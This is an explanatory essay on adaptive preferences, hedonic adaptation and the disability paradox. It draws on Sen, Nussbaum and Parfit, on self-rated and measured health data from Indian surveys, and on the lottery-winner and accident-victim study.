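# Adaptive preferences, hedonic adaptation and the disability paradox: when contentment shows well-being and when it hides harm

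## What it means to adapt, and how contentment is measured

In research on well-being, adaptation is the process by which people come to live with their circumstances, through changes in what they do, want, expect or feel. Asking people is the most direct way to find out how they are faring, but adaptation makes their answers harder to interpret. By 2023, close to 90% of the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). When someone in poor circumstances gives a contented answer, the life may be good in ways that an observer has missed, or the person may have stopped noticing what is wrong or expecting anything better.

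The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished, because they knew no other way of living. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum's account of their earlier outlook is a reconstruction, but their later demands make it hard to believe that they had lacked nothing before.

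Connie Panzarino's case points the other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) quotes her account of her life at 42: she was mostly paralyzed, could swallow only pureed food, and depended on assistants to reposition her every 20 minutes. She also ran a private psychotherapy practice, owned her home, served on several boards, traveled, and took her blender out to dinner with friends. Readers can see from these details that her life had a good deal in it, without relying on how she felt about it.

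### Wants, feelings and the judgments of two groups

An adaptive preference is a want, or the absence of one, that a person forms in response to restricted options. The philosopher Jon Elster introduced the idea through Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Nussbaum's example is Jayamma, a worker at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma did not protest or yearn for another arrangement. Philosophers disagree about whether forming a preference in this way makes it defective. Serene Khader acknowledges in *Adaptive Preferences* that what looks like an adaptive preference may be a sensible response to bad conditions.

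In hedonic adaptation, the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances weakens over time. It can follow good or bad changes, and it can happen without any change in what a person wants. A man who has lost the use of his legs may grieve less each month and still want to walk. Wants can also change without any improvement in feeling, as when a girl whose family will not pay for school stops wanting to go but is no happier.

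Writers on the subject often run the two together. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, quotes the economist Amartya Sen on the ill and undernourished person who has learned both to have "realistic" desires and "to take pleasure in small mercies". The desires are a matter of preference and the pleasure a matter of feeling, and evidence for a change in one is not yet evidence for a change in the other. (Sen's best-known illustration, the Bengali widows who seldom called themselves ill, may involve neither, if the widows simply did not know that they were.)

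The disability paradox is that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, while most outsiders expect them to have a poor one. The term describes this gap without explaining it. Disabled people may have adapted, outsiders may have guessed badly, the two groups may be using the rating scale differently, or all three may be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disabled people in most studies rate their well-being somewhat lower than nondisabled people rate their own, but far higher than nondisabled people predict.

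### Three accounts of well-being

How well a person's reported contentment reflects their well-being depends on what well-being is. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into the three kinds set out in Parfit's (1984) *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant rather than unpleasant experience, while desire theories define a good life by how far the person gets what they want. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whatever they think of them. Parfit suggests that the good things might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bad things might include being deceived and losing liberty or dignity.

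The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of an orphan monk who began his training at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He may now stay a monk, or work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other two lives would be like, and he stays. Suppose he then tells an interviewer that he rates his satisfaction with life 9 out of 10.

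A hedonist would ask only whether the monk's days are pleasant. If they are, his rating of 9 is fair evidence that he is doing well, and his ignorance of gardening doesn't matter. On the simplest desire theory, he is also doing well, because he has what he wants. Other desire theorists consider what he would want if he knew the relevant facts. For them the 9 is weak evidence, because he gave it without knowing those facts. An objective list theorist would ask whether the monastery gives him friendship, knowledge and some real say in how he lives, and would count his satisfaction in its own right only if satisfaction is on the list.

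Whether an adaptation improves a person's life depends on the kind of adaptation and the theory of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this point to people who become disabled. Getting used to an unpleasant experience can raise their well-being according to hedonism, because they suffer less. Replacing old goals with more attainable ones can raise it according to a desire theory. According to an objective list theory, learning a new skill might raise well-being, but the other two changes would do so only through any pleasure or satisfaction the list includes.

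Each account of well-being has its own trouble with contented people. Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that would give its user the convincing experience of, say, writing a great novel. He thought it would be a serious mistake to plug in. If he was right, a pleasant state of mind is not all that matters, and it matters less when it depends on losing touch with one's situation. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from life when they care about things other than pleasure, so we would expect people to dislike the machine even if hedonism were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case.

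Desire theories seem more vulnerable to adaptation, because a person can fulfill a larger share of her desires simply by wanting less. Parfit offers them two defenses. One is to count the preferences a person would have had in the other lives open to her. Suppose I would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*. Then staying home is better for me, even though I would have regretted neither. Similarly, a person's life can be worse than an available alternative even if she is glad of it throughout.

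Parfit's other defense concerns desires that are easy to satisfy. He imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense craving every morning, which a free and endless supply satisfies. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, making someone an addict would benefit them. Parfit finds this implausible and proposes to count only global preferences, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it, such as the preference not to be an addict.

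Adaptive preferences are still hard to criticize from within a desire theory. On the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing benefits a person only if she actually desires it. It is not enough that she would desire it if she knew more. A woman who has stopped wanting an education would then gain nothing directly from getting one until she wanted it again.

An objective list avoids this problem, but somebody has to write it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Nussbaum's early lists of basic human capabilities included the exercise of the five senses. Since she required every item for a flourishing life, the lists ruled out flourishing for anyone blind or deaf. From about 2000 she reworded the item as being able to use the senses, in whatever combination a person has. This matters for the disability paradox because an outsider's list can contain the same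 mistaken expectations as an outsider's guess, and testing disabled people's reports against such a list would repeat the mistake.

### The measures

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from four kinds of question. They differ in how much they require people to make a judgment rather than report how they feel or function.

Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) uses the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD treats a score of 4 or below as low. Other surveys use a scale of 1 to 7. The phrase "these days" is meant to prompt a considered evaluation instead of a passing mood. Earlier questions can affect answers, so the OECD advises against asking this one right after items on health or household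 finances. People also tend to give higher ratings over the telephone than face to face, so small gaps between groups mean little if the surveys reached the groups in different ways.

Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment. Researchers measure it by asking people repeatedly through the day. Large surveys generally ask about yesterday instead, which is cheaper. In the OECD's version, people rate how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). They rate positive and negative feelings separately because a person can have plenty of both in one day. The questions cover only one day because, over longer periods, people report what they remember or how they feel in general. Any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the OECD considers the questions unsuitable for samples under 2,000.

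Quality-of-life questionnaires cover several areas of life, and many combine the answers into a score. The OECD's list of areas includes standard of living, health, personal relationships, safety and free time. Clinical questionnaires add symptoms and everyday tasks such as walking and dressing. Lowered expectations affect a patient's answer about whether she can climb a flight of stairs much less than her answer about how satisfied she is with her health. Two questionnaires can therefore give different results for the same patient just because they use a different mix of items.

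Self-rated health is the answer to a single question such as "How is your health in general?", usually on a scale from excellent to poor. Self-reported morbidity, also used in the literature on deprived groups, is the illness people report in a survey rather than illness found by examination. Self-rated health predicts mortality. *The Increasing Predictive Validity of Self-Rated Health* found that, in American data, mortality was 15% higher among people who called their health good than among those who called it excellent, 37% higher for fair and 78% higher for poor. The association often remains after adjustment for objective measures. *Self-rated health in late adolescence as a predictor for mortality* (2024) reports that in UK Biobank, a large British health study, poor self-rated health was the strongest predictor of death among men and the third strongest among women.

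A measure can predict well within a population and still mislead when used to compare populations. If everyone in a poor district rates their health one step too high, the sickest will still give the lowest ratings and die soonest, but the district will look healthier than it is. Jylhä (2009), in *What is self-rated health and why does it predict mortality*, accepts that age and culture may shift the ratings but still considers them a valid measure of health.

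Life satisfaction is in a similar position. Job dissatisfaction predicts resignations and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce, so the ratings carry information. OECD (2025) reviews a prominent critique of subjective survey data, the replies to it, and methods for handling differences in how people use a scale, and concludes that the data are meaningful for policy. That is a good reason to keep collecting them, but two people who both answer 7 may not be equally well off.

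### From circumstances to a number

Jylhä's model of how people rate their health can be extended to contentment in general. As *A simple measure with complex determinants* describes it, a person reviews the relevant facts (diagnoses, symptoms, limitations), compares them with some reference group, and picks the answer that fits best. With feeling added, the chain runs as follows:

circumstances → knowledge of them → standard of comparison → feeling → number reported

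This chain is a simplification, because people can feel pain without first making a comparison, and mood affects which facts they recall. But it is useful for locating adaptation, which can occur at any step.

Adaptation can change a person's circumstances. A newly disabled person who learns to use a wheelchair and rearranges the kitchen can do more than before, so a higher rating reflects a better life. The word "adaptation" applies more loosely to what people know about their circumstances. The women in Andhra Pradesh may never have learned that their condition counted as malnutrition, so they had no earlier judgment to revise.

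People may compare themselves with others, with their own past, or with what they had hoped for, and adaptive preferences change the last of these standards. The wording of a question can push people toward one standard or another. Sargent-Cox, Anstey and Luszcz (2010), in *The choice of self-rated health measures matter when predicting mortality*, followed 1,733 Australians aged 65 and over and compared three versions of the health question: one with no stated reference point, one against others of the same age, and one against the person's own earlier health. They found that the choice of version matters when predicting mortality. Standards can also rise over time. Between 1980 and 2002, fewer Americans called their health poor, but fewer also called it excellent. This pattern fits improving health combined with rising expectations, though the trend alone cannot prove it.

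In pure hedonic adaptation, a person's feelings fade while their knowledge and standards stay the same. Feelings can also persist after standards have fallen. Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's book, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She found the abuse painful and bad, but seems to have thought it was just something women had to put up with. Asking how she felt yesterday might have revealed pain that asking how satisfied she was with her marriage would have missed.

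Finally, people may come to rate the same feeling differently. Someone who has spent months in intensive care may reserve the bottom of the scale for that experience, and so rate an ordinary bad week a 5 when they would once have rated it a 3. Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in how a person understands the question or uses the scale.

A hypothetical example shows how these routes can lead to the same score. Ana and Ben have the same spinal injury, and both know their circumstances accurately. Their circumstances and the standards they judge them by are each rated from 0 to 10, and their reported satisfaction equals 5 plus circumstances minus standard.

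| | Circumstances | Standard | Reported satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the injury | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Both, soon after it | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana, two years later | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben, two years later | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Both have returned to their baseline, the level of satisfaction they reported before the injury. Ana got there by changing her life. She still cannot walk, but she has an adapted apartment, a job she likes and a way to get to it. Ben rarely leaves his room and has come to expect little else. If a survey recorded only satisfaction, the two would appear equally recovered.

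More questions would help to distinguish the two cases. If asked to rate their old lives by their current standards, Ana would still say 7, while Ben would say 10 (5 plus 8 minus 3). Real memories are less reliable than this arithmetic, but a lowered standard should produce this kind of discrepancy.

Questions about yesterday would also help because the formula doesn't measure how Ben feels during the day. If he is as cheerful as Ana from hour to hour, a hedonist will count the two as equally well off. If he is sad most of the day, we couldn't tell from his 7. A desire theorist would need to find out whether he has stopped wanting to go out or has only stopped expecting to. On an objective list, Ben is three points worse off than Ana regardless of how either of them feels, provided that whoever scored their circumstances at 5 and 8 knew what to look for.

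## How deprived groups report their own health

Health is one of the few parts of life in which researchers can check people's reports about themselves. A farmer may call his health good when a cuff shows that his blood pressure is dangerously high. Illness is therefore useful for testing whether people know their own circumstances, which is one step in the chain from circumstances to a reported number. Sen used a few observations, mostly from India, to raise the problem, and researchers have argued over them since.

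### The widows of 1944

In 1944, just after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed the village of Singur, near Calcutta. It was India's first public health survey, according to Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap's *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017). Sen recalls in *Objectivity and Position* (1992) that widows hardly ever reported "indifferent health", while widowers complained of it "massively".

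This is surprising because Sen found rural Indian women systematically worse off than men in death rates, literacy and diseases of poor nutrition. Later writers often cite figures for the contrast, usually 45.6% for widowers and 2.5% for widows. Some say these figures cover only people who called their health "indifferent", while others say they also include people who called themselves ill, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

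People often draw stronger conclusions from the survey than it supports. A widow who did not complain may have felt well, may have felt weak but thought that was normal for a widow, or may have known she was ill and seen no point in telling an interviewer. Her answer alone doesn't show which is true, or that the widows were sicker than the widowers. Men who outlive their wives are often old, so the widowers may really have been in worse health.

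Who answers the survey also matters. In many Indian surveys, one member of a household reports on everyone's health. Dilip (2002), in *Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India*, used a later survey of this kind, in which the head of the household usually answered. He recommended that women interview women to get a fuller picture of their health problems.

Sen also had broader evidence than the widows' answers in Singur. In India at the time of his lecture, women died at higher rates than men from a few months after birth until the age of 35 or 40. Yet women typically reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less. This comparison is more informative than the one from Singur because death rates do not depend on what anyone tells an interviewer. The comparison is still imperfect, because some young women died in childbirth without any long illness to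 report. Childbirth doesn't explain the excess deaths among small girls, but their parents would have reported the girls' illnesses for them.

### Kerala, Bihar and the United States

Sen also compared places. In the early 1990s, life expectancy was more than 70 years in the southern Indian state of Kerala, against an Indian average of 57, yet Kerala had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness in India. Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, two poor northern states, had very high death rates and very low rates of reported illness. Christopher Murray and Lincoln Chen extended the comparison to the United States and found that Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Ranked by self-report, Americans were the sickest of these populations, Keralans came next and Biharis were among the healthiest, which is the reverse of their order by life expectancy.

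The Indian part of the pattern persisted across national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014. Srinivasan and colleagues found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal, Punjab and Andhra Pradesh, and far below it in Assam, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. In the 1950s, interviewers looked for observable signs of illness, such as a day in bed, a restricted diet or an inability to carry on normal activities, but later rounds counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, which leaves more to the respondent's judgment.

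Sen's explanation is that medical care has two effects on the figures. People who see doctors regularly are ill less often, because doctors treat them. They also learn what is wrong with them, so they can report it. Schooling helps with both, since educated people are better able to recognize an illness and more likely to do something about it. A simple formula shows how the effects combine:

reported illness = actual illness × share of it that people recognize

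Suppose that half the people in a district are ill, but only 30% of those who are ill recognize it. A survey would record 15% of the district as ill. After a school and a clinic open, the share of people who are ill falls to 40%, and 70% of them recognize it. The survey now records 28% as ill, so reported illness has almost doubled even though health has improved.

The formula suits some conditions better than others. As Sen points out, a headache or nausea is itself part of being ill, and a doctor can hardly diagnose pain in someone who feels none. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so people rarely know they have it unless someone measures it.

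Kerala reports so much illness partly because people are more likely to recognize it, but also because fewer die young and more reach the ages at which chronic disease is common. Dilip analyzed a 1995–96 survey of 24,401 Keralans, in which 67 per thousand people aged 15 to 39 reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, compared with 234 per thousand of those aged 60 and over. The rate of ailments lasting more than 30 days rose from 11 per thousand among children to 162 per thousand in the oldest group.

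An older population accounts for part of Kerala's figure, especially for chronic disease, but probably not for most of a gap as wide as the one Sen described. Suppose two states have the same illness rates in each age group, 234 per thousand for people over 60 and 95 per thousand for everyone younger. If 6% of people are over 60 in one state and 12% in the other, their overall rates will be about 103 and 112 per thousand. For chronic illness alone, with rates of 162 and 20 per thousand, the older state's overall rate would be about 30% higher.

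Within Kerala, Dilip found the same pattern that Sen had found between states. People in the more developed south had 52% higher odds of reporting an ailment than people in the north, after adjustment for age and other characteristics. The odds were 41% higher in the households that spent the most per person than in those that spent the least. Nearly all of that difference came from chronic conditions, which people in the top quarter by spending reported at a rate of 59 per thousand, compared with 25 per thousand in the bottom quarter.

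Richer Keralans may really have had more heart disease and diabetes. They also went into hospital more often, at 88 per thousand a year compared with 58 for poorer Keralans, and people seldom forget or overlook a hospital stay. But hospital stays also depend on access to care and the ability to pay for it, which Dilip concluded could create artificial differences between groups.

### Reasonable beliefs that are false

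A villager in Bihar who says that he is well may be wrong without being foolish or dishonest. Sen calls this kind of belief positionally objective, meaning that other people in the same position would reach it too. For example, the moon looks small to anyone on earth, although it is large. A person's position can include what he has learned, which doctors are within reach and how ill everyone else in the village seems to be, as well as his location.

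Sen also applies the idea to a coin toss. If a fair coin has landed and you can see it but I cannot, even odds are still the right ones for me to accept. Similarly, someone with no symptoms, test result or diagnosis may reasonably believe himself healthy, although a doctor with a blood pressure reading has better evidence.

To find out how healthy a patient is, we have to combine observations from several positions, such as the patient's and the doctor's, and decide how much weight to give each. Sen calls the result trans-positional objectivity. The doctor's reading should count for more when the question is about blood pressure, and the patient's own report should count for more when the question is whether the patient is in pain.

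A problem with the idea is that almost any mistake becomes objective if we describe the observer's position in enough detail. Sen's example is a terrified man who mistakes a rolled umbrella for a gun. Anyone equally frightened might see a gun, so his perception is objective from the position of a terrified person, though not from that of someone looking at the umbrella in good light.

Sen accepts this consequence and uses it. The belief that women's health needs no special attention might be objective from the position of a rural Indian woman with a particular upbringing, no schooling and a strong wish to conform. It is not objective from the position of rural Indian women in general, because others in that position can and do see things differently. (Why women might accept unequal treatment is a further question, about wants rather than knowledge.)

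Sen's account explains why low reports of illness follow a social pattern instead of varying at random. It also gives a reason to expect the reports to change when people's positions change. It doesn't predict how much illness any particular group will fail to report, so that has to be estimated from data.

### Testing the claim within India

If deprived people tend to overlook their illnesses, they might report less illness than better-off people do. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested this prediction in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), using three nationally representative Indian surveys from 1995 to 2004. People with no education reported worse health than those with the most education on all four outcomes studied: any self-reported morbidity, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the last year, and poor self-rated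 health.

Srinivasan and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, which compare the odds of something in two groups. The odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People with no education had 1.49 times the comparison group's odds of any self-reported morbidity. The ratio was about 2.5 for sickness in the last 15 days and about 1.5 for sickness in the last year. If 10% of the most educated had been sick in the last 15 days, a ratio of 2.5 would mean that about 22% of those with no education had been.

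Srinivasan and colleagues then ran their own test on a national survey from the first half of 2014 and also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness.

These results are strong evidence against the simple version of the claim, that the most deprived individuals report the least illness, but they don't refute the comparison between states. A laborer in Kerala can report more illness than his landlord while Kerala as a whole reports more than Bihar. Srinivasan and colleagues found both patterns.

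Even among individuals, whether higher-status people report more or less illness depends on how status is measured. In Dilip's study of Kerala, richer people reported more illness than poorer people. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023) treats this as the usual pattern in Indian surveys and contrasts it with death rates, which are higher among the poor. Education and spending may measure different things. Spending is harder to interpret, because a household with a sick member may spend more on treatment and so look richer.

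A deeper problem is that the tests do not separate how many people are ill from how many recognize that they are. Suppose that 60% of the poor and 30% of the rich are ill, and that the poor recognize half of their illness while the rich recognize 90% of theirs. A survey will then find that 30% of the poor and 27% of the rich report being ill. Researchers might take the higher rate among the poor as a sign that the reports are sound, because the poor are in fact ill more often. But the survey would show an odds ratio between the groups of about 1.2, when the true ratio is 3.5.

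A finding that the poor report more illness rules out only under-reporting extreme enough to cancel or reverse the real difference. It is compatible with both milder under-reporting by the poor and perfect reporting by both groups. Reported illness is actual illness multiplied by the share of it that people report, and data on reported illness alone cannot separate the two.

In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, Chen and Mahal (2010) tried to detect differences in the standards people use to rate their own health. They used the 1995–96 national survey, which covered about 34,000 people aged 60 and over, to compare people's ratings of their overall health with the hospital stays, chronic illnesses and disabilities they reported. If two groups with the same conditions rate their health differently, they may be using different standards. Region affected how women rated their health.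 Within regions, Chen and Mahal found little sign that education or gender affected ratings.

This gives some support to Sen's comparison between states and is evidence against schooling as the main influence on individuals. But if everyone without schooling rated their health exactly one step too high, the method could not distinguish this from better health. The chronic illnesses in the comparison were also self-reported, so an undiagnosed disease would be missing from both sides. Anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people that all respondents rate, are another way to compare standards. Examining people is the more direct check for silent disease.

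### Reported and measured disease

Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Non-Communicable Diseases Prevalence in India*, used a 2007 survey of 12,198 adults in six states. Interviewers asked people whether they had ever been diagnosed with each of several diseases. The interviewers also measured blood pressure, lung function and eyesight, and asked standard questions about the symptoms of angina (chest pain caused by heart disease) and depression. The table gives the age-adjusted percentage of people with each condition in the poorest and richest fifths by wealth.

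| Condition | Poorest: diagnosed | Poorest: measured | Richest: diagnosed | Richest: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 5.3 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Angina | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Vision problems | 5.1 | 19.5 | 6.6 | 12.4 |
| Depression | 2.4 | 10.1 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Asthma and lung disease | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Diagnosed high blood pressure is nearly three times as common among the rich as among the poor, but the rates are close when blood pressure is measured. The poorest and richest report angina diagnoses at about the same rate, although angina is three times as common among the poorest. Lung disease is the exception, since more people report a diagnosis than fail the breathing test.

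The angina and depression figures are based on answers about symptoms, not on direct measurements like blood pressure readings. The angina questionnaire is also imprecise. In a study in Bangladesh, it identified only 53% of the cases that cardiologists diagnosed. Still, poor respondents did tell interviewers about chest pain when walking uphill, or about weeks of sadness and exhaustion, but they rarely had a diagnosis. Deprived people may therefore under-report heart disease because they haven't been diagnosed, rather than because they haven't noticed that something is wrong.

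Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, made the comparison between Indian states that Sen's argument requires. They used a 2010 pilot survey of people aged 45 to 85 in four states. Staff took each person's blood pressure three times and asked whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure.

| State | Reported high blood pressure | Had a high reading | Of those with a high reading, did not report it |
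|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33 | 33 | 57 |
| Punjab | 20 | 54 | 75 |
| Karnataka | 16 | 41 | 74 |
| Rajasthan | 3 | 47 | 94 |

Across the four Indian states, 43% of respondents had high blood pressure readings, but 17% reported having the condition. Kerala had the highest self-reported rate but the lowest measured rate. In Rajasthan, very few people reported high blood pressure, though measurements showed that it was common.

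Kerala's reported and measured rates of high blood pressure match at 33% partly by coincidence. More than half of the Keralans with high readings did not report the condition, while 28% of those with normal readings did. Many of that 28% were presumably taking medication that worked. If we count everyone who reported the condition despite a normal reading as having it, the rate rises to about 52% in Kerala and 48% in Rajasthan, so Kerala no longer looks healthier. The difference in awareness remains, with Keralans reporting nearly two-thirds of their high blood pressure and Rajasthanis about 6%. The samples were small, roughly 300 people in each state from only two districts, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

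Treatment probably also explains why, in *Cognitive impairment and reporting of hypertension among adults in India* (2025), more rich adults reported high blood pressure than had it when measured. In the poorest fifth of households by spending, 20.2% of adults reported it and 29.4% had it when measured. In the richest fifth, the figures were 34.3% and 31.4%. People whose pills have brought their blood pressure down will correctly report a diagnosis even though their reading is normal.

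Nichols, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of using self-report versus objective measures of cardiometabolic conditions*, dealt with this by counting people as having a disease if they either tested positive or took medication for it. They used data on 55,392 people, nearly all aged 45 or over, from the 2017–19 national survey that followed Onur and Velamuri's pilot. For each group, they calculated the share of people with a disease who reported it, which corresponds to the share recognized in the formula above.

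Among people with high blood pressure, 51% reported having it, and among those with diabetes, 57% did. For high blood pressure, the share was 48% among people who had never been to school and 59% among those with a graduate education. For diabetes, the figures were 50% and 65%. The gap between city and rural residents was at least as large for high blood pressure, with 60% and 46% reporting it. Interviewers asked about medication only if people had reported a diagnosis, which makes the self-reports look somewhat more accurate than they were.

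The poor do under-report more, but by less than in the imaginary case of 50% and 90%. With recognition rates of 48% and 59%, high blood pressure would have to be about 24% more common among people without schooling before the two groups reported it equally often. In this sample it was more common among the educated (49% against 38%), and self-reports exaggerated the difference. An odds ratio of 2.5 for recent sickness would be hard to attribute to a distortion of this size, and the true difference would, if anything, be larger.

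Women reported 58% of their cases of high blood pressure, compared with 45% for men, and both sexes reported the same share of their diabetes cases. Contrary to what the Singur widows might suggest, being a woman in India does not by itself make a person less likely to know that she has either disease. Perhaps pregnancy and childcare bring women into contact with clinics more often, or perhaps attitudes have changed since 1944.

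Younger women with high blood pressure are still much more likely to be undiagnosed if they belong to a disadvantaged group. *Undiagnosed hypertension and its associated factors in India* (2025) covers 126,564 women aged 15 to 49 with high blood pressure from a 2019–21 national survey, 41.4% of whom had no diagnosis. The share was 55.9% in the Scheduled Tribes, a historically disadvantaged category that the Indian constitution recognizes, and 38.7% among women outside the officially disadvantaged groups. Rural and urban women had nearly the same rate, unlike in Nichols and colleagues' older sample.

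Sen named both schooling and medical care as influences on whether people recognize their illnesses, and the later evidence favors care. In Onur and Velamuri's data, literate people were slightly less likely to be unaware of their high blood pressure, but years of schooling made no difference, and the gaps between states were far larger. Educated and illiterate people alike need a blood pressure reading to learn that they have the condition.

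None of these comparisons tests self-rated health. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* (2021) argues for using such ratings partly because they can reflect symptoms of undiagnosed disease. In American and British data, they also predict death. But *The Health of India's Elderly Population* (2015) found weak or no correlations between older Indians' ratings of their own health and objective tests. The ratings and the tests may well measure different things, since we can learn little about how much pain a person is in from a weak grip or a poor result on a breathing test.

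### Unrecognized illness and well-being

A woman who does not know she has high blood pressure has not got used to it or given up wanting to be free of it, so cases like hers are not evidence of hedonic adaptation or adaptive preferences.

The poor respondents with chest pain are different because they already feel worse. A hedonist would count the pain of walking uphill against their well-being, whether or not they know what disease they have. After years of pain, they might also come to see it as normal. Sen suspected something similar when he suggested that women reported little illness partly because they accepted discomfort and illness as part of life.

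The main theories of well-being disagree less than usual about silent disease. On an objective list theory that includes health, the woman with undetected high blood pressure is already worse off. Sen (1987) similarly argues in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that illness and undernourishment are bad for people whether or not they are inclined to answer questions about their welfare. On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wants to see her grandchildren grow up and a stroke will prevent it, even though she doesn't know this. According to hedonism, she loses nothing today, but the stroke will later deprive her of years of pleasant life.

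Her survey answer is a poor guide to that loss, and it may get worse when her prospects improve. If a nurse finds her high blood pressure and prescribes a drug, she may live longer. But she will also have a diagnosis to report and something new to worry about, so she could rate her health lower than before.

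## How feelings fade after life events, poverty and better housing

People can know exactly what has happened to them and still mind it less as time passes. Five years after his wife's death, a widower has forgotten nothing important, but he may go whole afternoons without thinking of her. Until the 2000s, many psychologists thought this process, called hedonic adaptation, was nearly complete after almost any event. Their best-known evidence was a small study of lottery winners and people paralyzed in accidents, although its results did not match that view.

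### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery winners and accident victims*, compared 22 people who had won between $50,000 and $1 million in a lottery, 22 who had won nothing, and 29 who had been paralyzed in accidents. Each person rated, from 0 to 5, how happy they were in general at present and how happy they remembered being before.

| Group | People | Happiness before, as recalled | Happiness now |
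|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 3.77 | 4.00 |
| Controls | 22 | 3.32 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 29 | 4.41 | 2.96 |

The winners rated themselves only 0.18 points above the controls, a gap that chance could easily produce. They also took less pleasure in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Brickman and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that a big win makes ordinary pleasures seem small by contrast and that winners get used to the new pleasures money buys.

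About a year after their injury, the accident victims' average happiness was 2.96, down from a recalled 4.41. On a scale of 0 to 10, that would be a fall from nearly 9 to about 6. They were happier than Brickman and colleagues had expected and still above the original scale's midpoint of 2.5, but well below their own baseline. Many people believe the study found that the victims returned to their old level of happiness within two years, but it did not, as Hiller (2023) points out in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*

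The recalled 4.41 is open to doubt, since it is more than a point higher than the controls' rating of their own past. People who have lost a great deal may remember the time before as better than it was. The accident victims may also really have been unusually happy. Clark, Diener and colleagues suggest in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that outgoing people may do more of the things that lead to spinal injuries. The controls' present rating of 3.82 is therefore a useful second comparison, and the accident victims were 0.86 points below that too. The Association for Psychological Science notes in *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* that later readers overlooked this difference, although it was statistically significant.

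The finding about the winners is weaker than its fame suggests. If happiness ratings typically differ by about a point from one person to the next, a comparison of 22 people with 22 others will usually miss a true difference of less than about 0.6 points, so a lottery win could have made people a good deal happier without this showing up in the results. Brickman and colleagues also interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone's feelings fading.

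### The treadmill and the set point

Brickman and Donald Campbell had already proposed in 1971 that people live on a hedonic treadmill. As their circumstances improve, they expect more, so they need further gains just to stay as happy as they were. Set-point theory, which grew out of this idea, adds that each person has a characteristic level of happiness and returns to it after good and bad events. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* attributes the strongest version to David Lykken and Auke Tellegen. In that version, the return is quick, complete and inevitable, and genes and personality account for nearly all lasting differences in well-being.

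Early long-term evidence seemed to support the idea that feelings fade after life events. Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing followed Australians for eight years and found that people reacted strongly to good and bad events, then tended to return to their earlier level of well-being. But they combined many kinds of events, some of them minor, so we can learn little from the average about how people respond to a particular event, such as losing a wallet or losing a child.

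Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why feelings fade, and these have different implications for how well the person is doing. One is that people change what they compare their situation with. A family that moves from one room to three compares the new apartment with the old one at first, and later with the neighbors' apartment. The family no longer sees the three rooms as a gain, even though the rooms are no worse than before.

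Feelings may also fade because people pay less attention to what caused them. A constant noise drops into the background, which leaves the mind free for anything new that might need a response. Similarly, a newly widowed man may think about his loss all day, but a few years later only when something reminds him. His average day can then improve a great deal, even if the loss hurts as much as ever when he thinks about it.

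A third reason feelings fade is that people think less about an event once they can explain it. Someone who loses a job without warning may replay the last meeting for weeks, then stop when she learns that the whole department closed. Explanation can also dull pleasure. A surprise gift, for example, is less exciting once the recipient has worked out why it came.

Finally, people change what they do. A widow who joins a choir and starts having dinner with her sister has new sources of pleasure. Her rating goes up because her life has improved, as Ana's did in the earlier example of two people with the same injury.

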